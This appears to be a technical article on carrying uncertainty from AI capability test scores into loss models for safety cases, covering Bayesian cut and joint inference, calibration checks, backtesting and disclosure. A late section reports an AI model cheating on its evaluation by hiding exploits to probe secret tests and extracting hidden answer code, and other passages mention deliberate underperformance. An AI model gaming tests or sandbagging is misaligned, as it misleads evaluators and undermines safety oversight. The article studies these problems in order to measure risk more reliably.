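Suppose five imputed capability scores for a new system lead to predicted losses of 10, 14, 7, 12 and 17, each with a variance of 9 from the residual noise and the fitted parameters. The average prediction is 12. The deviations from it are −2, 2, −5, 0 and 5, and their squares add up to 58, so $B = 58/4 = 14.5$. The total variance is

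$$9 + 1.2 \times 14.5 = 26.4,$$

and the standard deviation rises from 3 to 5.1. If the safety limit is a loss of 20, the chance of exceeding it rises from 0.4% to 6%.

Five draws are few for estimating a variance. If the predictions are roughly normal, a 95% interval for the true between-draw variance runs from about 5 to 120. With 100 draws and the same $B$, it would run from 11 to 20. Rubin's method accounts for the uncertainty from having few draws by replacing the normal distribution with a *t* distribution, which has fatter tails, and the chance of exceeding the limit becomes about 8%. *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation in Bayesian Two-Step Procedures* (2025) describes the number of imputations as a compromise between accuracy and the amount of computation. In a safety case, saving computation is rarely a good reason to stop at five draws when $B$ is larger than $W$.

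The rule works best when the predictions are roughly normally distributed, so for a logistic risk curve, the analyst can apply it to the log-odds. For a single yes-or-no event, the average of the predicted risks is the answer, and the analyst doesn't need the rule.

The theory is less settled when the imputed values are also used to refit the second model. *Uncertainty in the Design Stage of Two-Stage Bayesian Propensity Score Analysis* (2018) covers medical studies that first estimate each patient's chance of receiving a treatment, then use that estimate to assess the treatment's effect. It notes that the procedures are closely related to multiple imputation but calls a formal Bayesian justification "elusive", so it judges them by how they perform in repeated use.

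### Matching the method to the available information

The table lists the methods by what information the analyst has from the first stage. An analyst with more information can always use a method further down the table, but loses some accuracy by doing so.

| What the analyst has | Method | What it needs besides | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data for both stages | Bootstrap of the whole pipeline | Residual noise | Few independent tasks, all passes or all failures, biased scores |
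| Many posterior draws | Monte Carlo propagation | Draws of the second model's parameters, residual noise | Missing correlations, very rare outcomes |
| A few draws, or a slow second model | Multiple imputation with Rubin's rule | The variance of each prediction | Very few draws, strongly skewed predictions |
| A standard error and a nearly straight second model | Delta method | Variance of the fitted parameters, residual noise | Strong curves, flat spots |
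| A standard error and a curved second model | Monte Carlo propagation from an assumed distribution | The same, plus a choice of distribution | A wrong distribution, especially in the tails |
| Covariance matrices for both fitted models | Murphy-Topel correction | The new case's input error, residual noise | Attenuation, noise that varies with the inputs |
| Only a point estimate | Sensitivity analysis | A defensible range for the error | No range that anyone can defend |

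An analyst who has only a point estimate has no variance to carry forward, but can still ask how wrong the estimate would have to be to change the conclusion.

In the worked example, the limit is 8 units above the prediction, the slope is 5, and the residual standard deviation is 3. Suppose the developer tolerates a 5% chance of exceeding the limit, and ignore the error in the line. The limit must then be at least 1.645 standard deviations away, so

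$$\frac{8}{\sqrt{9 + 25 s^2}} \ge 1.645,$$

which holds as long as $s$ is below 0.77. If the error is a fixed bias instead of a random one, the conclusion fails once the test underestimates capability by more than 0.61. A reviewer who knows the test can then judge whether errors of that size are plausible.

Some information about the error is usually available. If the number of tasks is known, it can be used to estimate a plausible minimum for the sampling error, such as 8 percentage points for a score of 55% on 40 independent puzzles. Published intervals for similar systems on the same test can also help estimate the error.

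The analyst can also bound the chance of exceeding the limit, which lies between almost zero and 16% if the true capability is within 1 unit of the estimate. This range comes with no probabilities, so the analyst can't treat its middle as more likely than its ends. Giving the error a uniform distribution, as JCGM does when only limits are known, would turn the range into a single figure of 2.5%. That figure assumes that every capability within 1 unit of the estimate is equally likely, but if the test is biased, the true capability could easily be near one end of that interval.

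Bounds and standard errors can be combined when some errors are measurable and others aren't. *Plausibly Exogenous Instruments in Probit Models* (2026) does this for an instrument that may violate its assumptions. For any assumed size of violation, it gives an estimate with its own Murphy-Topel variance. An AI evaluator could similarly assume that a test underestimates capability by 0, 0.5 or 1 unit, calculate a full prediction interval for each, and report the lowest and highest endpoints. The predicted loss has no upper limit unless the evaluator can defend an upper limit on the bias.

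## Should the two stages be fitted together or kept apart?

Refitting a loss model to first-stage draws can bias the fitted slope, because the first stage does not use data on the losses that past systems caused. Those losses are evidence of how capable the systems were, and statisticians disagree about when an analyst should use that evidence.

Write $z$ for the past systems' test results, $x$ for their true capabilities, $y$ for their losses and $\theta$ for the loss model's parameters. A joint model samples from

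$$p(\theta, x \mid y, z) = p(\theta \mid x, y)\; p(x \mid y, z).$$

In words, we draw capabilities that fit both the test results and the losses, then draw parameters that fit those capabilities and the losses.

Cut inference samples from

$$p_{\text{cut}}(\theta, x \mid y, z) = p(\theta \mid x, y)\; p(x \mid z).$$

Here the capabilities come from the partial posterior, which ignores the losses. Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017), in *Better together?*, write the difference between the two as a single factor:

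$$p(x \mid y, z) \propto p(x \mid z)\; p(y \mid x).$$

The last factor, called feedback, measures how well a set of capabilities explains the losses. Cut inference drops it.

The plug-in design samples from $p(\theta \mid \hat x, y)$, with the capabilities fixed at their estimates. Lipman and Rodriguez point out that all three designs average the same second-stage posterior, $p(\theta \mid x, y)$, over different distributions for $x$. They also show that the cut posterior is the closest approximation to the joint posterior that leaves the first stage's results unchanged, though it may not be close.

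### Why cut draws flatten the slope

In the earlier loss example, each unit of capability adds 4 units of loss, the residual noise has variance 2, and true capability and test error each have variance 1. The partial posterior for a system that scores $z$ has mean $z/2$ and variance 0.5. Suppose an analyst draws one capability value for each past system from its partial posterior and fits a line to the draws.

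On their own, the draws look right because their variance is $2/4 + 0.5 = 1$, the same as that of the true capabilities. But each draw is $z/2$ plus random noise unrelated to the system's loss, so only the $z/2$ part contributes to the covariance with the losses. That covariance is 2 instead of 4, which makes the fitted slope 2, half the true value. The losses have a total variance of $4^2 + 2 = 18$, of which the fitted line explains $2^2 \times 1 = 4$, leaving a residual variance of 14 instead of 2.

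Taking more draws doesn't help, because each one gives a slope of about 2. Larin and Kowal, who derived these results, find the bias surprising because plugging in the posterior mean gives the correct slope of 4. The random amounts the analyst added to represent test error act as new measurement error.

A joint model avoids the bias by using the losses as well as the test scores to draw capabilities. For example, suppose a system scored 0 but caused a loss of 6. Based on the test alone, its estimated capability is 0, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If we know the noise variance and that the slope is 4, the loss implies a capability of $6/4 = 1.5$. Weighting each source by one over its variance (2 for the test and 8 for the loss) gives a capability of 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Draws made this way have the right covariance with the losses, so the estimated slope is 4. In practice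 nobody knows the slope beforehand, so a program alternates between drawing capabilities given the current slope and drawing a slope given those capabilities.

This bias arises because capability is an input to the second model. Lipman and Rodriguez instead study pipelines in which the first-stage quantity is the second model's outcome, as when a forecaster fits a trend to estimated time horizons. In their linear example, which assumes a flat first-stage prior, cut inference gives unbiased coefficients and the same posterior variance as the joint model.

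### A joint fit from draws alone

An exact joint fit needs the first model and its raw data, which pollution researchers rarely have. Larin and Kowal approximate the joint fit using only the published first-stage draws.

They start from importance sampling, which gives more weight to draws that fit the outcomes better. In its basic form, it weights complete draws, each containing a capability value for each system. With 200 systems, hardly any draws fit all the losses well. In one of their examples, one draw out of 1,000 received more than 40% of the weight.

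Their first algorithm, independent importance sampling, treats each system separately:

1. For each system, weight its draws by how well they explain that system's own loss, given the current slope and noise variance.
2. Pick one draw per system according to these weights, and combine them into a set.
3. Draw a new slope and noise variance given this set, and return to step 1.

This is accurate when the errors in different systems' capabilities are independent. The second algorithm, adjusted importance sampling, allows for correlated errors. It builds several hundred sets in step 2, weights each by how plausible its *combination* of capabilities is, and picks one. The weights come from a normal approximation, with correlations estimated from the first-stage draws. The calculation inverts a covariance matrix, so an analyst who uses the plain sample covariance needs more draws than there are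 systems.

Larin and Kowal tested the methods on 100 simulated datasets of 200 observations each, with the same slope and variances as in the loss example. They then repeated the simulation with correlations of 0.3. The model was simple enough for them to compute the exact joint fit as well.

Bias reduced the coverage of the cut posterior's 95% intervals for the slope to zero. With 200 observations, the interval extends only about 0.6 either side of 2, which leaves it well short of the true value of 4. More data would narrow the interval around the wrong value. The adjusted algorithm's estimates and intervals closely matched those of the exact joint fit.

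The table gives each method's average distance from the exact joint posterior. For two distributions of the same shape, this distance is the gap between their centres.

| Method | Slope, independent errors | Slope, correlated errors | Noise variance, independent errors | Noise variance, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted importance sampling | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Independent importance sampling | 0.016 | 0.338 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
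| Plug-in, posterior means | 0.108 | 0.101 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Basic importance sampling | 1.455 | 1.430 | 9.1 | 6.3 |
| Cut | 1.958 | 1.959 | 11.5 | 8.1 |

When errors are correlated, the independent algorithm estimates the slope less accurately than the plug-in does. When Larin and Kowal raised the correlation to 0.5, even the adjusted algorithm was no better than the plug-in for the slope, although its estimate of the noise variance was ten times closer to the true value. They consider the plug-in adequate for someone who wants only a point estimate of the slope.

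The simulation favours the joint fit because the data come from exactly the model that the fit assumes. The first-stage errors are also normal, which suits the adjusted algorithm's approximation. But a real test can give a skewed posterior, for instance when a system solves 39 of 40 puzzles.

The choice can change a study's conclusion. Larin and Kowal found a harmful effect of pollution on death rates with every method they compared except cut inference, whose interval for the effect included zero. An analyst who chose cut inference out of caution would have reported no clear effect.

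### Fitting the model and predicting a new case

To predict the loss from a new system, Monte Carlo propagation draws the system's capability from the test's posterior distribution, without using any losses. These draws are the right input, and using them is compatible with Larin and Kowal's result, because the new system hasn't caused any losses yet. Past systems' losses are known, so the capability draws used to fit the loss model should take them into account.

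Larin and Kowal state two conditions for this. The new system's capability must not be linked to any observed outcome, and it must be independent of the past systems' capabilities once we know all the test results. The first condition holds until somebody records losses that the system caused.

The second is doubtful when all systems take the same benchmark. If the benchmark underrates every system, the past losses may be higher than the scores suggest, which is evidence that the new system is underrated too. An analyst can allow for this by including the new system in each first-stage draw, even though it has no loss of its own to match. The past losses then inform the new system's estimate through the correlations between systems.

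The next table shows the results of mixing the methods. A new system from the same population scores 4, so its capability has a posterior mean of 2 and a variance of 0.5. The safety limit is a loss of 14, and there are enough past systems that the error in the fitted line is negligible.

| How the analyst fits the loss model | Input for the new system | Predicted loss | Standard deviation | Chance of exceeding 14 |
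|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model | Draws | 8 | 3.2 | 2.9% |
| Plug-in, posterior means | Posterior mean | 8 | 3.2 | 2.9% |
| Plug-in, posterior means | Draws | 8 | 4.2 | 7.9% |
| Cut | Draws | 4 | 4.0 | 0.6% |

The first two rows are correct. The third counts the test error twice, and the fourth understates the chance of exceeding the limit by a factor of almost five, even though its standard deviation is too large.

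Averaging over many systems would hide this failure. In Larin and Kowal's simulation with independent errors, the cut method's prediction intervals covered the outcomes well but were too wide. With correlated errors, its intervals were among the few that were nearly calibrated. In the loss example, the cut method's 95% intervals cover about 98% of outcomes across the whole population. For the system that scores 4, they cover only 89%, and almost all the misses are losses above the upper end. The flattened slope harms predictions most for unusually capable systems, which a safety case is likely to be about.

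### When the second model is wrong

Jacob and colleagues start from the opposite worry. If the second model is wrong, feedback can spoil a first-stage estimate that was sound.

Suppose a past system scored 4, but its recorded loss is 0 because the victims never reported the attacks. The test alone gives a capability estimate of 2, with a standard deviation of 0.7. A joint model that treats the recorded loss as accurate lowers the estimate to 0.4 and the standard deviation to 0.3. The missing reports have made a capable system look harmless, and this wrong estimate has a smaller standard deviation than the correct one from the test alone. Cut inference keeps the capability estimate at 2 but doesn't correct the loss model. If reports are missing for many systems, the fitted slope will be too low under all three designs.

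Drug research has the same problem. According to Jacob and colleagues, researchers generally understand how the body processes a drug better than how the drug affects the body. Some therefore fit the processing model separately, so that errors in the effects model can't distort it.

They also discuss a study that has the same structure as a capability score and a loss model. Its first stage estimates how common human papillomavirus is in each of 13 countries from infection counts, and its second relates those estimates to cervical cancer cases. The second model allows only for chance variation in the number of cases. If countries also differ in, say, cancer screening, a joint model has to account for much of the resulting difference in cases by revising the infection rates. Jacob and colleagues include this study among four examples in which a modular approach outperforms the full joint model.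 Larin and Kowal's simulation can't reveal this kind of failure, because its second model is correct.

Lipman and Rodriguez found another apparent failure of the joint model when they analyzed voting records from the US House of Representatives. Their first stage identifies members whose preferences are the same on procedural and final votes, and their second selects characteristics that explain which members do this. In 20 of 21 Houses, each design selected at most five of the 21 candidate characteristics. In the remaining House, the joint model selected 17, while the cut and plug-in designs selected the same three. Nobody knows the correct number, so this is only indirect evidence, but they suspect that the joint model is misspecified.

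Some researchers also object to feedback on principle. *Validating uncertainty propagation approaches for two-stage Bayesian spatial models using simulation-based calibration* (2025) keeps health data out of its pollution estimates partly because pollution affects health and not the reverse. This is a weak reason for cutting feedback, because an effect can be good evidence of its cause, as smoke is of fire.

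Song, Pramanik and Datta (2025) argue in *Neural Variational Cut Posteriors without Upstream Data* that many analyses may share the same first-stage estimates, so the data or modelling choices of any one analysis should not revise them. This is a better argument for keeping the stages apart, but an analyst can use outcome-aware draws to fit a loss model without publishing them as new capability estimates. Doing so leaves the shared estimates unchanged, although a wrong loss model can still distort its own slope.

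#### Partial feedback

An analyst can also allow some feedback. Carmona and Nicholls (2020), in *Semi-Modular Inference*, introduced a method that moderates the second model's influence on the first-stage quantity instead of removing it. With the loss model's parameters known, it amounts to

$$p_w(x \mid y, z) \propto p(x \mid z)\; p(y \mid x, \theta)^{w},$$

where $w = 0$ gives the cut posterior and $w = 1$ the joint posterior. For the system with unreported losses, the capability estimate is 2 at $w = 0$, 1.4 at $w = 0.1$, 0.7 at $w = 0.5$ and 0.4 at $w = 1$. Even a small weight has a large effect here, because the loss model claims to be much more informative than the test.

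*Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) describes the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. If the first stage has little data, a little information from a doubtful second model can reduce the uncertainty without adding much bias. Jacob and colleagues propose choosing between the full and modular designs by how well each predicts the data. With only a few recorded losses, this comparison would be very noisy, so $w$ would be chosen mostly by judgment.

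### Data access and computation

All three designs need past losses to fit the second model. They differ in what they need from the first stage and how much computation they take.

| Design | What the first-stage team must share | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | One estimate per system | One fit of the second model |
| Cut | Posterior draws | One fit of the second model per draw |
| Approximate joint, by importance sampling | Posterior draws | One long fit, with new weights at every step |
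| Exact joint | Raw test results and the first model | A new fit of both stages for every risk model |

Moss could build a joint model of METR's results because data on individual tasks were public. A developer may be unwilling to release the tasks or results of a dangerous-capability test, but it could still publish a few thousand posterior draws. If each draw covers all the systems, the adjusted algorithm can allow for correlated errors.

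The cut design fits the second model many times, but these fits can run in parallel and take little computation if the model is small. In Lipman and Rodriguez's study, the first stage took most of the computing time, so cut inference took only a little longer than the plug-in. The joint model needed almost five times as many iterations as the separate first stage.

Refitting the second model for every first-stage draw is slow when that model is large. Song and his co-authors' largest example relates air pollution to deaths from heart disease in California and has 2,737 second-stage parameters. Fitting the model separately for each draw took 330 hours. Their method trains a neural network to turn any first-stage draw into a distribution for the second stage's parameters. It took 35 hours and gave nearly the same result. A simpler approximation took under two hours but was five times as far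 from the full calculation. These methods make cut inference faster but don't remove the bias in the slope, because they all approximate the cut posterior.

### A capability score and a speculative risk model

*Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* (2026) describes cutting feedback as a method for cases where analysts trust the first module but not the second. That description seems to fit a score from 40 hacking puzzles combined with a risk model based on expert judgment.

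For the current cyber models, fitting the stages together or separately makes little difference. Experts supply the models' parameters for a stated capability level, so nobody fits a slope that noisy scores could flatten. The calculation also includes no recorded losses, so the feedback factor is constant and the joint and cut posteriors are the same. But if a joint model treated the experts' answers as data about particular systems, an optimistic panel could wrongly lower the estimated capability of a system that had done well on the test.

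The choice will matter once there are enough recorded incidents to fit a loss model. The slope should then come from a joint fit or one of its approximations, since the cut design would make capability look less dangerous than it is. If all systems take the same test, a plug-in fit with posterior means is an alternative that takes less computation. For an argument that a system's capability is below a limit, there are good reasons to keep the test's own posterior. An evaluator can check and approve the test result without studying the risk model, and the result doesn't change when that model is revised. *Optimization-centric cutting feedback for semiparametric models* (2025) lists modular development among the reasons for cutting feedback. A developer making a safety case also has an incentive to show low capability, and with full feedback it could lower its system's estimated capability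 by changing the risk model.

However, a test can miss a skill, or a system can deliberately underperform on it. High losses may then be the first sign that the score is too low, and an analyst who cuts the feedback discards that evidence. So it makes sense to calculate both the joint and the cut posterior for any system with recorded losses. In the example with unreported attacks, the joint estimate is 2.3 of the test's standard deviations below the test's own estimate. A gap that large suggests the test, the loss model or the incident records are wrong, and someone should find out which is wrong before using either estimate.

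## How can a pipeline's stated uncertainty be tested?

An analyst who has carried first-stage error into a prediction still needs to check that the resulting intervals are wide enough. A single outcome can't show this, because even a correct 95% interval misses one time in 20. Simulation-based calibration tests the pipeline on many artificial datasets for which the analyst knows the truth. Backtesting compares predictions with real outcomes that the analyst set aside.

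### Simulation-based calibration

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, introduced the method for any program that produces posterior draws. For a capability test followed by a loss model, it works as follows:

1. Draw a "true" capability for each system and "true" parameters for the loss model from the prior distribution, meaning the probabilities the analyst assigned before seeing any data.
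2. Simulate test results from those capabilities, and simulate losses from the same capabilities and the drawn parameters.
3. Run the whole pipeline on the simulated test results and losses, exactly as on real data.
4. Take $L$ posterior draws of some quantity, such as the slope, and count how many lie below its true value. This count is the rank, and it runs from 0 to $L$.
5. Repeat about 1,000 times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

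Given the simulated data, the true value is a draw from the correct posterior distribution. If the pipeline is correct, its $L$ draws come from that same distribution, so the true value is equally likely to take any of the $L + 1$ ranks and the histogram is flat. A flat histogram also means that intervals of every width have the right coverage, as Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) note in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*.

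The histogram's shape helps diagnose a fault. If the posterior distributions are too narrow, the true value often falls outside the draws, so the ranks pile up at both ends in a ∪ shape. Posterior distributions that are too wide give a ∩ shape, and a bias in one direction gives a lopsided histogram.

The analyst can rank a new system's predicted loss in the same way. In the worked example with a known line, the plug-in prediction has a standard deviation of 3, while the correct prediction has one of 5.8. In 1,000 simulations, a correct prediction should put about 50 cases in the bottom 5% of ranks, and the count would rarely fall outside 30 to 70 by chance. The plug-in prediction would put about 200 cases there and about 200 in the top 5%.

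### What the test found for two-stage models

Villejo and colleagues applied this test to two-stage models in *Validating uncertainty propagation approaches for two-stage Bayesian spatial models using simulation-based calibration* (February 2025). The first stage estimates an exposure, such as humidity, across a region from 80 noisy measurements. The second stage relates the exposure to an outcome at 80 other places. They simulated 1,000 datasets and ranked the second stage's intercept and slope.

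The plug-in method failed for both parameters, producing ∪-shaped histograms. Resampling here means refitting the second model to each of 30 first-stage draws and averaging the results. It showed no deviation from a flat histogram.

They also proposed a "Q method", which fits the second model only once. It adds an error term to the estimated exposure and gives that term the covariance matrix from the first stage. Both this method and a "low-rank" version, which reduces computation by describing the error on a coarser grid, passed the test.

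In two further experiments, the outcome was a count of cases in each area. One used the standard model, in which the logarithm of the expected rate depends on the area's average exposure. The plug-in failed again, resampling and the full Q method passed, and the low-rank versions deviated slightly. The other modelled the rate at every point and then averaged it over the area, which makes the model strongly nonlinear. Every method showed some bias in the intercept. For the slope, resampling still gave the right posterior distribution, but the Q methods deviated slightly.

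Letting the data decide how much first-stage error to carry can bring the results back towards the plug-in's. The Q method has a scaling parameter, which they fixed at 1. When they estimated it instead, it tended to become very large, which shrank the error term.

The success of resampling seems to contradict Larin and Kowal, who found that the same procedure halved the slope. The results probably differ because the first-stage errors were of different kinds. In the spatial simulations, a known covariate accounted for most of the variation in exposure, so the main errors were in its coefficient and in the overall level. Such errors move all the exposures together. The outcomes provide almost no information about a shared error in scale, because the slope can compensate for it, so resampling loses little by ignoring the outcomes. Larin and Kowal gave every case its own independent error, as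 large as the real differences between cases. A capability score from 40 puzzles has both kinds of error, so neither result settles how well resampling would work on AI data.

An analyst could also mistake this bias for overconfidence when reading the histogram. If the prior allows positive and negative slopes and the draws lie too close to zero, the true slope is above nearly all of them when it is positive and below nearly all of them when it is negative. The combined histogram then has a ∪ shape, as it would with overconfidence. Splitting the simulations by the sign of the *estimated* slope separates the two faults. Each half still has a ∪ shape if overconfidence is the only fault, but piles up at one end if there is attenuation.

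### A pipeline can pass by ignoring the data

A program that ignores its data and always returns the prior distribution will pass a test for uniform ranks, because the true values were drawn from that same distribution.

This failure is serious for a safety case. In the loss example with a true slope of 4, losses across all systems have a mean of zero and a variance of 18. A pipeline that did not use the test scores and predicted a loss between −8.3 and 8.3 for every system would have 95% coverage across all systems. But systems that score 4 have an expected loss of 8, and the interval would cover only about 54% of their outcomes.

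Modrák and colleagues solve this by also ranking quantities that depend on the data. They particularly recommend the likelihood, which measures how well a set of parameters fits the simulated data. The true parameters usually fit the data much better than random draws from the prior, so if a program ignores the data, its ranks cluster at one end. Villejo and colleagues ranked only individual parameters and left this stronger check for later work.

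Another weakness is that the prior may cover many situations that have little to do with the system under review. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) propose testing the pipeline near the observed data instead. In the procedure described in *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025), the analyst draws parameters from the posterior for the real data, simulates a new dataset from each draw, and refits the model to the real and simulated data together. The ranks of the drawn parameters should again be uniform. For a system that solved 39 of 40 puzzles, this tests the pipeline where the puzzles provide little information, a region that a test across the whole prior might barely cover.

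Testing can be slow. Resampling took Villejo and colleagues 36 seconds for one dataset in their simplest model, so 1,000 datasets would take about 10 hours. They also warn that every new model, prior or algorithm needs its own test. If the second stage is a panel of experts who need weeks to answer, nobody can rerun it 1,000 times. An analyst can still test the code that combines the experts' answers, but not whether the experts are well calibrated.

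### Backtesting on held-out outcomes

Backtesting checks a pipeline against real outcomes, rather than against simulated data that satisfy its assumptions. The analyst hides the outcomes for systems released after some date, fits both stages to the earlier systems, predicts the hidden outcomes, and counts how many fall inside their intervals. The pipeline may use only information that was available at the time, so if someone later corrected a task length, the analyst must use the original value.

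With few systems, the count is weak evidence. Suppose a reviewer accepts a pipeline when at least 9 of 10 independent 95% intervals contain the outcome. A sound pipeline passes with probability

$$0.95^{10} + 10 \times 0.95^{9} \times 0.05 \approx 0.91.$$

A pipeline with 69% coverage, like the plug-in in the worked example, passes 13% of the time. If the reviewer initially thinks a pipeline is equally likely to be sound or to have 69% coverage, a pass raises their confidence that it is sound to 87%. Milder faults are much harder to catch, and a pipeline with 88% coverage passes about two times in three.

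With 40 independent systems and a rule of at least 36 hits, a sound pipeline would pass 95% of the time and the one with 69% coverage only about 0.2% of the time. But frontier systems aren't independent, because they share tasks, and successive models from one developer share data and training methods. Suppose the ten systems come from two developers, and each developer's five intervals either all contain the outcome or all miss it. The sound pipeline then passes 90% of the time and the bad one 48%, so a pass raises the reviewer's confidence that the pipeline is sound from 50% to only 65%.

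More cases are hard to collect. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had previously measured, partly because some were no longer public and others needed major changes to the software that runs them. The backtest by Pimpale and colleagues used test windows as short as two months.

The available cases may also be unrepresentative. METR publishes a time horizon for a public model once it has an estimate it "can stand behind", and it lists GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without one. It cites limited capacity as a general reason for gaps, but this publication rule would also leave out systems that the method measures badly. A backtest on the remaining systems would then look too good.

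Counting hits and misses treats a near miss the same as a large one. A reviewer can instead divide each prediction error by its stated standard deviation, square the results and add them up. With normal errors and ten independent systems, a reviewer who rejects pipelines whose sum exceeds 18.3 accepts a sound one 95% of the time and the plug-in from the worked example 10% of the time. Both figures are slightly better than with the 9-in-10 rule.

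Ten cases are nearly useless for testing predictions of rare harms. Even if each system has an 8.5% chance of exceeding its safety limit, as in the worked example, there is a 41% chance that none of ten independent systems will exceed it, and the plug-in figure of 0.4% would then look right.

#### When the held-out outcome is another estimate

A backtest has to compare a capability forecast with a later test result, which has its own error. If that error is as large as the forecast's, a correct 95% interval for the *true* capability contains the test result only about 83% of the time. A reviewer might then reject a sound pipeline, so the analyst should widen the interval to allow for the error in the test result.

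A backtest can miss errors shared by the forecast and the later test. If a benchmark makes every system look weaker than it is, a forecast based on old scores can still predict the new scores very well. The backtest then supports the prediction of the score but gives little evidence of what the system could do in real use.

### Errors that both tests miss

Simulation-based calibration normally uses the same model to generate the data and to analyse them, so it can't show that the model is wrong. Talts and colleagues write that it checks only the computation. An analyst can partly guard against a wrong model by simulating data from a different one, as *An approach to robust Bayesian regression in astronomy* (2024) suggests for comparing how well models cope with wrong assumptions. For a capability test, the simulations could include errors shared between systems, mislabelled task lengths,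 or occasional enormous losses. This shows how much damage a simulated fault would do, but not whether the real data have it.

A backtest can reveal a wrong model form if the form fails within the period tested, but it can't rule out a later failure. The growth curves that Moss fitted to METR's data gave nearly the same values for the past, but their forecasts differed by years.

Neither test shows whether evaluators drew out a system's full ability. METR tries out software and settings on a small set of development tasks, then runs the system six times on each test task and checks that its token budget was large enough. If the settings are still poor, the system scores too low. When this happens to all systems, a pipeline can predict the next low score accurately and pass every backtest, even though an attacker with better software could get better performance from the same system. Evidence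 about whether scores are too low must come from outside the pipeline, such as from a second team that tries to get a higher score.

### Three horizons for one system

The rules for scoring a test can matter more than any of the errors its interval accounts for. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

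METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the horizon with two other rules. The last column below applies the lognormal approximation used earlier to the 20-hour limit from METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Approximate chance of exceeding 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | 14% |
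| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | 77% |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | – |

Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, so the percentages only illustrate how much the scoring rule can change a safety argument. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the standard rule puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

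None of the rules is right for every purpose. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. But if the safety case is about hacking, finding and exploiting a hidden weakness is close to the ability in question, so scoring it as zero could be badly misleading.

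The bootstrap can't include this uncertainty because it applies one scoring rule to every resample. Simulated pass-or-fail data with no cheating in them can't reveal it either. It is better to carry each rule through the whole pipeline and report the final risks side by side. Averaging the two percentages in the table to get 46% would require a reason for weighting the rules equally, and it would hide how the conclusion depends on the choice of rule.

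METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research, based partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. That is reasonable, but those sources also have errors, and a quantitative safety case would have to carry those errors forward instead of the horizon estimate's. METR also thinks prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so new runs with clearer instructions might bring the three figures closer together.

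Scoring is likely to become harder. METR's next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, METR researchers scored AI-designed evaluations and found none of them useful. For such tasks, evaluators can at least have several people score the same work and treat their disagreement as part of the first-stage error.

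### What a safety case should disclose

A reviewer can't repeat a calculation from a score and a verdict. To repeat the propagation, and to try other assumptions, the reviewer needs the following:

- The first-stage posterior draws, with each draw covering all systems at once. Larin and Kowal note that analysts can store such draws and share them across many later studies. A list of estimates with a covariance matrix is a reasonable substitute if the errors are roughly normal, but separate error bars lose the correlations.
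- A list of every input, showing which ones somebody measured and which ones a model or an expert imputed. For a time horizon, this includes the source of each task length.
- The errors that systems share, such as those from common tasks, common software or a common panel of experts, with the assumed size of each.
- The second model's formula, the uncertainty in its parameters and its residual noise. The reviewer also needs to know whether the developer fitted it to true values, raw scores or posterior means, since this determines whether the residual noise already includes test error.
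- The scoring rule, how many attempts it affected, and the final risk under any other rule that a reasonable evaluator might use.
- The results of calibration tests and backtests, including the systems left out and the reasons.
- The final risk with and without first-stage error. In the worked example with a known line, these are 8.5% and 0.4%, which tells the reviewer immediately that the capability estimate deserves most of the attention.

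If the developer widened an interval by judgment, it should publish the original interval too. METR published both in a November 2026 study of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving than before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the calculated speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

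That study also shows the limits of public disclosure. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment. If a developer has good reasons to keep data secret, an independent reviewer with full access could rerun the pipeline and publish the results. The safety case should then say what the reviewer saw and whether the developer could block the findings. METR made these disclosures for GPT-5.6 Sol, noting that OpenAI could legally stop it from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information.
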